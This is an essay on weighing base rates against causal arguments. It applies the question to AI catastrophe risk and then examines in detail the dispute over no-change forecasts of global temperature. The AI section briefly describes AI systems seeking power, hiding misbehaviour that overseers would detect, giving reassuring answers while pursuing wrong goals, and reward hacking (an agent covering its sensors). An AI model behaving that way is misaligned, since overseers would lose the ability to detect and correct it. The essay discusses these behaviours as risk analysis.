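# When naive base rates should and should not override mechanistic arguments about AI risk

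## Base rates, mechanistic arguments and what "override" means

People who disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe often disagree first about what counts as evidence. Some point out that writers have predicted many times that technology would destroy civilization, and that none of these predictions has come true. They are using a base rate, which is the frequency with which an outcome has occurred in a chosen set of past cases. Others give causal reasons why advanced AI differs from the technologies behind those predictions. They are making a mechanistic argument, which is an argument that an outcome is likely because identified causes would produce it. It is hard to know when the base rate justifies setting the mechanistic argument aside.

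Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, appealed to a base rate in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Bailey (2023) likewise appealed to the poor track record of doomsayers in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. This kind of argument dates back to at least 1830, when the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay answered people who thought society had seen its best days: "so said all before us, and with just as much apparent reason" (*Southey's Colloquies on Society*). Carlsmith (2021) made a mechanistic argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, setting out the causal case for worry step by step, with a probability for each step.

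### The outside view

The standard example of a useful base rate comes from planning a school curriculum. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote his own estimate, yet it was as optimistic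 as everyone else's.

Fox's teams were a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, without modelling the case at hand. The team had been taking the inside view by extrapolating from the chapters they had written. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that this makes their forecasts too optimistic.

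According to Kahneman, a crude average should beat the judgment of people who knew the project because their plan left no room for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that later delayed the work. Nobody could have listed these in advance, but other teams had met troubles of their own, and Fox's numbers already included the effects. A record of outcomes includes the effects of causes that no forecaster thought of. This is the best general reason to trust base rates and a good reason to distrust a tidy causal story.

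Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside-view forecast in this episode a fluke and admitted that Fox's informal survey was not up to scientific standards. His general case for the outside view depends on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. Fox could recall several teams that had attempted the same job, but there are no past arrivals of superhuman AI to recall, so people dispute which past cases belong in the reference class.

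### The mechanistic argument about AI

In its simplest form the argument has four premises:

1. Developers build AI systems more capable than people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. People fail to correct the systems in time.
4. The resulting harm is very large, up to the permanent loss of human control over the future.

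Carlsmith covers the same ground with six premises and a deadline of 2070. The argument links unintended aims to catastrophe through incentives. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands what power would let it do has a reason to acquire power, whatever its ultimate goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system could come to have the wrong aim if, for example, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head.

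Many readers balk at the third premise, since people normally fix products that misbehave. Carlsmith also expects bad incidents to prompt many corrections, including recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, but correction could still fail. Developers who penalize a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so visible failures may become rarer while the underlying problem remains. A company that withdraws a risky system may also fall behind a rival that keeps its own in use.

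Carlsmith's first premise is that such systems become feasible by 2070, which he gave a probability of 65%. The second is that there are strong incentives to build them, which he gave 80% if the first is true. The probability of both is therefore 52%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so the other four premises together reduce the 52% by a factor of roughly ten. A year later he raised the overall estimate to above 10%. These are one person's subjective estimates, which he described as highly unstable, but stating them lets readers see which step a critic rejects.

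Thorstad rejects the step about power because an agent that would find power useful would not necessarily seek it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument depends on systems being willing to accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes this. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, which it refused to do on moral grounds. This is decent evidence that current models understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do, since on Carlsmith's account a strategic system with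 the wrong goals would also give the reassuring answer.

None of this involves a base rate. If Thorstad's objection is right, the argument fails, and whether it is right does not depend on how many earlier prophecies of doom came true. Much of the public debate mixes objections to the mechanism with appeals to base rates. Shermer, for example, makes four objections to the mechanism, including that it needs a long chain of ifs, before he mentions the historical success rate.

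### Three uses of a base rate

Suppose someone accepts that no premise is obviously false and still brings up the record. There are three things they might mean.

They might mean to **override** a mechanistic argument such as Carlsmith's, that is, to let the base rate set the probability whatever the argument contains. Shermer comes closest to this among the writers above, but he also relies on the slow progress of AI up to 2017, and concludes only that there is plenty of time to build in safeguards. Inferring zero probability now from zero successes so far is too strong, because a run of cases without a disaster is compatible with many probabilities above zero. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff combined a standard statistical prior with a count of past inventions that had seemed threatening, none of which caused human extinction. This gave a chance of extinction between 0.61%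 and 6.33% per threatening invention, depending on how one counts. The figure depends heavily on the prior, as Freitas-Groff points out, but so would any figure drawn from a record with no extinctions.

Or they might offer the base rate as a **starting point**. Kahneman himself recommended this. His "baseline prediction" is the forecast you would make if you knew only a case's category, and you then adjust it for what else you know. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you guess higher. Designers of AI forecasters now instruct them to follow the same procedure. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language models as forecasters, has the model settle the base rate before it works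 through the specifics. Freitas-Groff wants the conversation about AI risk to start with reference classes but not end there.

A debate about jobs illustrates this adjustment. Past waves of automation caused hardship for displaced workers, then strong wage gains for many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on that history to suggest that work may stay plentiful even if AI advances a lot. It also reports other economists' reply that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. No earlier machine has done that, so a forecaster who starts from the historical record has to ask how likely it is and adjust the estimate accordingly, while one who overrides skips this step.

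Adjusting an estimate for the track record of similar predictions can count that record twice. Carlsmith had what he calls "outside view" doubts, because visions of the future of this general type usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He says he tried, "hazily", to include both doubts in his probabilities. A reader who lowers his 5% estimate because predictions of doom are usually wrong applies part of the same discount twice.

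The third possibility is that people who cite base rates want to shift the **burden of proof**. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), reviews a century of predicted collapses, from aerial bombing to overpopulation, and finds a strong public appetite for such stories. He still thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, but because so many earlier arguments had holes, he says they should "hold out for a full argument" before believing the next one. He particularly objects to forecasters of doom leaping from "possible in principle" to "soon". *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), which compares experts' sales forecasts with the growth of similar firms, makes a milder version of this argument in finance. It argues that although Amazon is known for its capacity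 to grow fast, anyone forecasting growth well above the base rate should have valid reasons.

A burden of proof is fair if somebody could meet it. Landau-Taylor's is at least specific, since he names the gap he wants filled. If a critic asks for more proof but cannot describe any argument that would be good enough, the critic is in effect letting the base rate override the mechanistic argument.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

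A little arithmetic makes these differences exact. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and a base rate can supply them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

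In an invented example, one in a hundred past alarms of a certain kind came true, so the prior odds for a new one are 1 to 99. Reviewers find no broken step in the argument behind the new alarm. If they reach that verdict for 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 8, the posterior odds are 8 to 99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 7.5%. If the reviewers are easily impressed and pass 80% of false alarms as well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their verdict leaves the probability at 1%.

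That second case is Macaulay's point. If earlier prophets had "just as much apparent reason", then apparent reason does not separate true prophecies from false ones and should not change anyone's mind. One can legitimately override a mechanistic argument by showing that arguments of this kind, examined this carefully, have been about as common when the danger was unreal as when it was real. This requires evidence about the arguments themselves, beyond a list of failed predictions. Setting the prior at zero is not legitimate, because zero times any ratio is still zero and no evidence could ever change the answer.

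The burden of proof can also be stated in this form, as a likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 1% and will believe an alarm only at even odds needs a ratio of 99. Freitas-Groff suggests revising in this way, by asking what odds ratio an intuitive argument for AI risk implies. But the formula doesn't supply the inputs, and the prior alone can outweigh everything else. Freitas-Groff's reference classes give starting probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

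### Benchmarks and out-of-sample tests

When outcomes arrive often enough, forecasters can score competing methods instead of arguing about which deserves more trust. They usually start with a benchmark, a simple forecast that a more elaborate method should beat. One common benchmark is the no-change forecast, which is that a quantity will stay at its latest value. If a weather service's forecasts of tomorrow's temperature were no more accurate than assuming it will match today's, they would add nothing, however good the physics behind them.

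The comparison is fair only if the test is out-of-sample, using data that the forecaster did not use to build the method. With enough adjustable parts, a method can fit any past record and still fail on the next case. If Fox had written down the histories of twenty teams, Kahneman could have built a rule from ten of them and checked it on the other ten. The sales-growth researchers picked their reference classes by backtest, running many versions of the method on past years and keeping the one that did best. This is sensible, but choosing the best version also fits the method to the past, so a clean test would need years that were not used to make the choice.

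Forecasts about advanced AI have had little testing of this sort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge anyone's calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The review calls for independent bodies to compare the influential models with outcomes as evidence comes in, giving them the kind of scrutiny that climate models receive. Scientists measure global temperature every year, so when critics proposed a no-change forecast as a rival to the climate models, anyone could check both against the measurements.

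## The argument for a no-change forecast of global temperature

The critics were two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green of Monash University and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. Armstrong had edited a handbook that condensed decades of research on forecasting into a checklist, which had 140 principles by 2007. In *Global Warming* (2007), they applied the checklist to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They concluded that nobody had produced a scientific forecast of warming, and that claims of warming had "no more credence than saying that it will get colder". Two years later, with the astrophysicist Willie Soon, they compared the accuracy of the IPCC's projected warming with that of a no-change forecast.

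They were trying to set aside a well-studied mechanism. Sunlight passes through clear air and warms the ground, which gives off the energy again as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation and send part of it back down, so adding more of these gases warms the surface. Green and Armstrong offered no rival mechanism. They argued that scientists understood the climate too poorly for any causal forecast to beat the assumption that temperature stays where it is. Their case runs as follows:

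1. Temperature has wandered up and down for 800,000 years without a lasting trend, and its causes are uncertain, so no change is the right benchmark.
2. The benchmark's errors are small, averaging 0.18°C at 20 years ahead and 0.24°C at 50.
3. A government should adopt a costly policy only if the forecast behind it comes from a method that usefully beats the benchmark.
4. The IPCC's projection does not beat it.

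### Where the premises come from

According to the checklist, forecasters should be conservative and predict less change the less they know. Green and Armstrong cite a study of annual sales in which no-change forecasts beat trend lines when the trends were uncertain. *Benchmark forecasts for climate change* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2008), an earlier draft of the 2009 paper, compares climate to the stock market, where so many influences interact that forecasters have struggled to do better than predicting that today's price will stay the same.

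Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, added evidence from ice cores, which scientists have used to reconstruct Antarctic temperature for the 800,000 years up to 1950. The reconstruction shows large, irregular swings and no obvious direction. To measure the errors of a no-change forecast, they used thermometer records, in the form of the annual global averages since 1850 published by the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre. They took each year's temperature as the forecast for each of the next 100 years for which there were data. The average error of the resulting 10,750 forecasts grew from under 0.1°C one year ahead to under 0.4°C a century ahead. They argued that with errors this small, even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

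Green and Armstrong's policy premise is that climate policy has no scientific basis unless there are valid forecasts of the temperature, of the effects of any change in it, and of what each proposed policy would do.

Their 2007 audit is weaker evidence than its count of violations suggests. They read the chapter evaluating climate models in the IPCC's latest report at the time, found enough information to rate it on 89 principles, and judged that it broke 72. Each of them spent about an hour on the ratings, using a checklist they had helped to develop, and nobody accepted their invitation to repeat the exercise. One serious complaint is that the chapter never compared the models' long-range forecasts with naive ones. Others, such as its failure to describe the decisions that the forecast might affect, have no bearing on whether the planet will warm. A badly documented forecast can still be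 right, so the head-to-head tests of forecasts matter more than the audit.

### The tests

The paper uses a single number, 0.03°C a year, to represent the IPCC's forecast. This was the central estimate in the IPCC's 1990 report, and the paper says the 1992 update kept it. The paper describes the number as the judgment of the people who wrote the report, reached by a process that nobody could replicate. That seems too harsh, since IPCC (1992) ran essentially the same simple climate model on a stated emissions scenario and came within 0.1°C of the 1990 figure of 3.3°C of warming between 1990 and 2100.

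The score for each contest is the relative error, which is the total error of the IPCC's rate divided by the total error of the no-change forecast. A score below 1 means the IPCC's rate did better. In the single-start tests, both methods forecast the whole period from one year's temperature. In the rolling tests, they forecast from each year in turn.

| Period | Temperature record | Starting point | Relative error |
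| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–2008 | Thermometers | Single (1991) | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008 | Thermometers | Rolling | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008 | Satellites | Single (1991) | 1.82 |
| 1992–2008 | Satellites | Rolling | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975 | Thermometers | Single (1850) | 10.1 |
| 1851–1975 | Thermometers | Rolling | 7.67 |

For 1992–2008, the IPCC's rate was slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast in three comparisons and much less accurate in the fourth. I would not read much into any of these results, and neither did Green and colleagues. When every forecast starts from the same year, an unusual starting year shifts every error, which is a good reason to prefer the rolling tests. In the rolling satellite test, the average error was 0.203°C for the IPCC's rate and 0.215°C for no change, a difference that Green and colleagues call too small to be of practical interest.

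Seventeen years is also too short to test forecasts at the longer horizons. Only one forecast in the rolling test covers 17 years, from 1991 to 2008, and on the satellite record the IPCC's rate missed by 0.61°C. The IPCC had warned in 1990 that the rise would not be steady and that clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more.

Policymakers care about longer periods, so the paper includes a longer test, which ends in 1975, just before the recent warming began. In the test, hypothetical scientists in 1850 notice the growth of industry, expect greenhouse gases to rise with it, and project warming at the IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year. The errors of this projection were 1.45 times those of the no-change forecast at horizons of one to ten years, 6.77 times at 41 to 50 years and 12.6 times at 91 to 100 years. The paper adds that the test was biased against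 the no-change forecast, because temperature drifted upwards over the period, rising in 66 years and falling in 59.

### Recalculating the long test

The problem is the rate of 0.03°C a year. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 gave that rate for its Business-as-Usual scenario, in which governments do little or nothing to limit emissions over the following century. With progressively tighter controls, the rate fell to 0.02°C and then to about 0.01°C a year. The same summary described 0.03°C a year as faster than anything in the past 10,000 years, so that rate cannot describe the period from 1850 to 1975.

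Green and Armstrong (2014) wrote in *Forecasting global climate change* that carbon dioxide had been increasing exponentially since the start of the Industrial Revolution, so the IPCC's model "would seem to apply over this whole period". This reasoning has some merit, because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. If the concentration had grown by the same percentage every year, the warming it caused would have continued at a roughly steady rate.

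But carbon dioxide's annual percentage growth rose a great deal. Its concentration went from about 285 parts per million in 1850 to 331 in 1975, an average increase of about 0.12% a year, according to ice core and air monitoring records combined by Our World in Data (2026). By 1990, according to the IPCC's summary, it was growing by 0.5% a year, and other greenhouse gases were adding to its effect.

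A fairer test would give the scientists of 1850 the actual rise in carbon dioxide and ask how much warming the mechanism implies:

warming = warming per doubling × log₂(final concentration ÷ initial concentration)

For the warming per doubling, the IPCC's sixth assessment has a best estimate of about 1.8°C. This is the transient response, meaning the warming reached by the time a gradual rise has doubled the concentration. The two forecasts for 1975 are then:

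- at the IPCC's Business-as-Usual rate, 0.03 × 125 = 3.75°C
- from the actual rise in carbon dioxide, 1.8 × log₂(331 ÷ 285) = 1.8 × 0.216 ≈ 0.4°C

So the test used 3.75°C as the warming expected from the mechanism, nearly ten times the 0.4°C that carbon dioxide implies. Methane and other gases would raise the 0.4°C somewhat, but not to anywhere near 3.75°C, and sunlight-reflecting pollution would lower it.

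The correction also doesn't depend on hindsight. According to the 1990 summary, which supplied the 0.03 figure, greenhouse gases together had risen since pre-industrial times by the equivalent of a 50% increase in carbon dioxide. Its temperature figures imply about 1°C of warming by 1990, or 1.7°C per doubling, which would give much the same answer. The summary even included a simulation of the warming from 1850 to 1990 based on the observed increases in the gases, so the IPCC's view of the test period was already available there.

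Over the 125 years, the 0.03°C line lies on average 1.89°C above the 1850 temperature. If its errors totalled 10.1 times those of the no-change forecast, the no-change forecast must have missed by between 0.17°C and 0.21°C on average. The corrected forecast, climbing steadily to 0.4°C, would have differed from no change by only 0.2°C on average. Even if it had erred in the wrong direction every year, its relative error could not have been much above 2. Since temperature did drift upwards, the real figure was probably much lower.

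The score of 10.1 therefore mostly measures how steep a line the authors drew. Their variations on the test support this. In the 2008 draft they ran the single-start test backwards from 1975 and got 10.4. When they replaced 0.03°C with 0.02°C, the score fell almost exactly in proportion, to 6.72, though they thought this made little difference. In 2014 they also tried a forecast of cooling by 0.01°C a year, and were struck that it beat the warming forecast at every horizon in a period when the world warmed. It won because a shallow line can stay closer to a nearly flat series than a steep one, even when it slopes in the wrong direction.

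Their 2007 audit had criticized the IPCC for apparently failing to "design test situations to match the forecasting problem". The long test has the same fault. The 2009 paper presents the test as an illustration of how to validate a forecast, and it does show how to do the calculations, but it provides very little evidence about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

### Ice cores and a new driver

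The 800,000-year ice-core record supports the claim that temperature has no permanent direction, but it contains whole ice ages, so it does not support the claim that temperature is stable. The argument bases that second claim on a different record, 158 years of thermometer readings, in which the no-change forecast's errors were small.

Those small errors also come from a period when, according to greenhouse theory, greenhouse warming was mostly modest. If the IPCC's Business-as-Usual projection were right, a no-change forecast made in 1990 would be about 1.5°C too low by 2040. The past average error of 0.24°C at the same 50-year horizon cannot show that a better method would be worthless in future unless greenhouse warming stays similarly modest.

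The argument for a no-change forecast depends on whether the climate record includes cases like the present one. Carbon dioxide varied naturally between ice ages and warm periods, then stayed roughly constant for a thousand years before industrialization. RealClimate's *Common Era CO2 data* puts the rise since then at 50%, from 280 to 420 parts per million. According to the IPCC's summary volume for its sixth assessment, the concentration is now higher than at any time in at least two million years, so the ice-core record contains no comparable case. The IPCC made a similar point in 1990 about using past warm periods as a guide to future climate. It said that a good analogue needs similar causes, and that it had found none for a climate altered by greenhouse gases.

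The 2008 draft cited the same ice cores as a reason to doubt that carbon dioxide drives climate, because they showed carbon dioxide following temperature by hundreds or thousands of years. But if carbon dioxide rarely changed first in the past, the record contains few cases of what happens when it does. The IPCC attributed the onset of ice ages mainly to slow changes in the Earth's orbit. Emissions could still cause warming even if past warming began with orbital changes, and the evidence about their effect has to come from physics.

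Green and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They called the belief that "things have changed", so that the past is no guide, "common, but invalid", and cited the economist Julian Simon, who won a bet that metal prices would not keep rising. By 2014 they were calling the claim that "this situation is different" an antiscientific attitude. They also showed 51 forecasters undated temperature records from two half-centuries of the industrial era, and argued that the two looked too alike for climate to be changing in a new way.

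People can wrongly think their own case is special, as Kahneman's curriculum team did, so there is good reason to be wary of claims that things have changed. But a rule against accepting such claims would forbid forecasters to account for any new cause, however well measured. Two stretches of a temperature curve can look alike and have different causes. A claim that things have changed should count for something when people can check the change without waiting for the forecast to come true. Here they could measure the carbon dioxide in the air and separately study how it absorbs radiation.

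To decide whether the last 800,000 years and the next century belong in one reference class, you have to decide whether the extra carbon dioxide matters. That is the question that the mechanism was supposed to resolve, so the base rate could not settle it independently.

### Schmidt's reply

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt answered the 2007 audit within weeks of its first presentation with *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. He parodied the checklist by scoring the critics on six principles of his own, giving them −2 for failing to be humble, for example, and +2 for seeking publicity.

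Green and Armstrong had warned that a model's fit to past data is little evidence that its forecasts will be accurate. Schmidt raised a substantial objection, replying that they misunderstood how modellers build climate models. A statistical model learns its parameters from the series it will forecast, whereas a physical model represents processes such as the way rising air lifts ice particles, and modellers check those processes against satellite observations and field campaigns. He wrote that modellers do not adjust them to match the twentieth-century temperature trend, so they can use that trend to test the model.

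He listed other tests of the same kind. Modellers had applied their models to the last ice age and to the climate of several thousand years ago, periods for which nobody had tuned them, and had forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Although none of these tests is a fifty-year forecast of global temperature, they show that parts of the mechanism worked outside the conditions in which modellers had developed them. The audit did not count this evidence in the models' favour.

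Schmidt also distinguished climate from weather. A weather forecast projects forward from today's conditions, while a climate projection estimates how the typical range of conditions shifts when something like the concentration of carbon dioxide changes. This distinction weakens one of the audit's better pieces of evidence, a study in which a simple statistical model beat eleven complex ones at forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The simple model won at forecasting three months ahead, when the starting conditions matter a great deal.

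Some of the reply is unfair. Schmidt wrote that the critics appeared to have talked to none of the climate modelling groups, but they had sent a questionnaire to 240 experts, most of them IPCC authors or reviewers, and received 51 useful answers. His complaints about the journal and the critics' choice of allies do not bear on the argument. He also said that IPCC projections had already beaten a naive forecast. RealClimate's *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007) links that claim to an article in *Science* but does not set out the comparison, and the critics' point was largely that such a comparison was missing.

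### From a benchmark to a prediction

In 2007 the pair wrote that recommending a no-change forecast "does not mean that we believe that climate will not change", only that current knowledge could not support a useful long-term forecast. By 2009 the benchmark had become a prediction that global temperature would stay within 0.5°C of its 2008 level every year for the rest of the century. The 2014 paper moved the base year to 2013 and concluded that there was no need to worry about climate change and no reason to act.

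The no-change forecast turns from a starting point into an override when it is given a narrow range. If scientists know too little to predict which way temperature will go, the range should be wide, and under the paper's own principles it should grow rapidly with the horizon. A range of 0.5°C either side for more than ninety years is a confident claim. The paper's own test gave reason to doubt it, because some of the long-range no-change forecasts had missed by more than 0.5°C. The worst, from 1911 to 1998, missed by 1.08°C.

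The policy premise has the same weakness. It requires the method that predicts warming to outperform a no-change forecast, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a forecast. The paper's claim that decision makers who had assumed no change would have had "no reason for regret" depends on how much harm a given amount of warming does, and the paper acknowledges that it did not address that question.

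Green and Armstrong were right about procedure, though. People who want governments to act on a forecast should specify it in advance, state the conditions under which it applies, keep the results, and compare them with those of simple alternatives. These alternatives can include more than a no-change forecast. Green and Armstrong suggested a naive forecast with a drift, and *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* describes a later comparison in which Fildes and Kourentzes included six other extrapolation methods. Green and Armstrong also followed their own advice in one important respect, by publishing a number, a base year and a margin, so that their forecast could be proved wrong by temperature measurements.

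## How no-change forecasts and climate models performed

Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), two forecasting researchers at Lancaster University, tested a climate model against a no-change forecast, which Gavin Schmidt had not done in his reply. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, they agreed with Green and Armstrong that climate modellers rarely tested their forecasts against simple alternatives, but they were less convinced that no change was the right alternative. Global temperature has climbed or stayed level for decades at a stretch, so they added methods that can follow a trend.

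### Ten and twenty years ahead

The statistical methods all used the Met Office's annual temperature record, which begins in 1850. One of them, Holt's linear trend, is a standard kind of trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that a quantity will keep changing as it has lately changed. It keeps running estimates of the current temperature and its yearly rise, and updates both as new data arrive:

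forecast for h years ahead = current level + h × current yearly rise

Fildes and Kourentzes also trained two neural networks, which are flexible statistical models that learn patterns from past data. One used only past temperatures, while the other also used past carbon dioxide emissions. The climate model in the comparison was DePreSys, the Hadley Centre's system for forecasting up to ten years ahead. It calculates winds, heat flows and ocean currents from physical equations, starting each forecast from the observed state of the air and sea.

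For each starting year from 1938 to 2006, Fildes and Kourentzes fitted the statistical methods to the data up to that year and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The Hadley Centre's forecasts started only in 1982. The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction.

| Mean absolute error (°C) | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 | 20 years ahead, 2002–2007 |
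| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.386 |
| Linear trend | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.355 | 0.195 |
| Neural network, temperature only | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.154 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.125 |
| Hadley Centre model | – | 0.127 | – | – |
| Number of forecasts | 60 | 16 | 50 | 6 |

For 1992–2007 the Hadley model's relative error was 0.63, so it easily beat the no-change forecast. But the linear trend, which contains no physics, did better, at 0.44. The comparison was slightly unfair in both directions. The Hadley team gave their model the actual greenhouse gas levels, which the statistical methods did not have, but Fildes and Kourentzes scored the model's raw forecasts, which were less accurate than the smoothed ones the team published. At one to four years ahead the Hadley model was the most accurate, with an error of 0.067°C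 against 0.084°C for the trend and 0.116°C for no change.

In the 20-year forecasts for 2002–2007, the network with emissions had a third of the no-change forecast's error. But there were only six of these forecasts, made from 1982 to 1987, and they overlap so heavily that they amount to little more than one test of whether a method predicted the warming between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

Over the longer periods, no change was more accurate than the trend method. The world warmed quickly until about 1940 and then hardly at all until about 1970, so a trend fitted in 1940 predicted continued warming for decades that had hardly any. No change was also more accurate on average in the ten-year forecasts for 1948–1991. Removing the 16 most recent of the 60 forecasts from the published averages gives an average error for those years of 0.134°C for no change and 0.219°C for the trend. Someone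 choosing between the two methods in 1991 by track record would therefore have chosen no change, but over the next 16 years its errors were more than twice as large as the trend's.

There are no Hadley forecasts for the flat decades, so this comparison can't tell us whether the physical model would have handled them better.

The success of the network with emissions is only weak evidence that emissions cause warming, though Fildes and Kourentzes took it as support. A statistical method can forecast better with a variable that happens to rise along with temperature, whether or not that variable causes the warming. Carbon dioxide warms the planet according to its concentration in the air, so adding that concentration to the network ought to have helped. For 20-year forecasts of 1978–2007, it instead raised the error from 0.131°C to 0.249°C, which was worse than the 0.175°C of the network given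 only temperatures.

### Forecasts for single places

The no-change forecast did much better against climate models at particular places. Fildes and Kourentzes compared temperature records from Albany, Athens, Colfax, Khartoum, Manaus and Matsumoto with the average of simulations from six climate models. The models' errors were 3.7 times those of the no-change forecast one year ahead and 2.7 times ten years ahead.

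The models did worse partly because these were long-run simulations that nobody had reset to match current conditions in each place, whereas the no-change forecast starts from a local temperature reading. A simulation that runs a degree too warm in Athens will be off by that degree at both one year and ten, but the no-change forecast gets worse as the horizon lengthens. That would explain why the models' disadvantage was smaller at ten years than at one.

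The other reason is that local temperatures vary much more than the global average, in which warm and cold spells in different regions partly cancel. The linear trend did not have the resetting problem, but it also lost most of its advantage. For ten-year forecasts of 1992–2007, its relative error was 0.44 for the globe and 0.96 for the six places. Over ten years, the warming that made it so accurate globally was too small to stand out from the local swings.

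So the same physics can give a useful forecast of the planet's temperature but a useless one of next decade's temperature in Khartoum. Someone planning for one city over ten years would have been right to prefer the local record to these simulations, but that would not have justified concluding that greenhouse gases do not warm the planet.

Fildes and Kourentzes came close to that kind of inference when they turned to policy. They wrote that it was "surely not plausible" to expect strong long-term performance from models with a poor decadal record, and called the emphasis on controlling carbon dioxide misguided. Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, explained why such models could still perform well over the long term. Over a decade, climate depends heavily on natural swings that begin in the ocean, which the models behind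 the IPCC's 2007 report were not designed to predict. Over a century, external causes such as greenhouse gases dominate. A strong or persistent external cause can dominate even in one region.

This reply could excuse any long-range forecast that fails early, except that scientists can measure the size of natural variation, and the steady warming effect of greenhouse gases should eventually exceed it. Fildes and Kourentzes thought the effect of emissions should be visible at 20 years even if noise hid it at ten. They also accepted that models meant for carbon dioxide levels nobody has yet observed cannot be judged only by their accuracy on past data.

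### Disputes over the comparison

Keenlyside, a climate scientist who worked on decadal forecasts, welcomed the study but doubted that its rankings were robust, because they changed with the period and the forecast horizon and were based on very few independent events. He thought it was still unclear whether the statistical methods were significantly better than the Hadley model. The figures for the linear trend support his view.

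Correct physics does little to ensure an accurate forecast over one decade. Keenlyside and colleagues forecast a spell of global cooling, using a model that started from observed conditions. The climate scientists at RealClimate offered them a bet against it, which they did not accept. According to RealClimate (2021), the scientists would have won easily. RealClimate (2015) reported that nobody had yet verified a skilful forecast of this type. Both sides accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but they disagreed about whether this particular model could predict the next few years.

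In *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, Green, Soon and Armstrong objected that Fildes and Kourentzes had not said in advance which method they expected to perform best, and that a different method performed best at each horizon. They therefore compared the no-change forecasts with the average performance of the six other statistical methods. Over 176 forecasts, the no-change errors were 5% smaller. For horizons of 11 to 20 years, using the full set of forecasts, the six methods did nearly 8% worse than no change.

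The objection about hindsight is a good one, especially for the six 20-year forecasts. But when the errors are recalculated from the published tables, the 5% average is entirely due to the linear trend, whose total error was 39% larger than that of no change. The other five methods together did about 1% better than no change, and three of them beat it individually. The critics also reported that averaging the forecasts themselves, which doesn't require knowing which method would do best, gave errors 8% smaller than no change.

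They left the Hadley model out of their comparison because it had supplied few forecasts, and only for short horizons. That was reasonable for a comparison of extrapolation methods, but it means their 5% is not evidence about whether a climate model can beat a no-change forecast.

### Projections published before the warming

All these tests were retrospective. A cleaner test is to compare old published projections with what happened next. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Schmidt co-wrote the paper, so it was partly a climate modeller's assessment of his own field, but the method is explicit and RealClimate (2019) links to the data and code.

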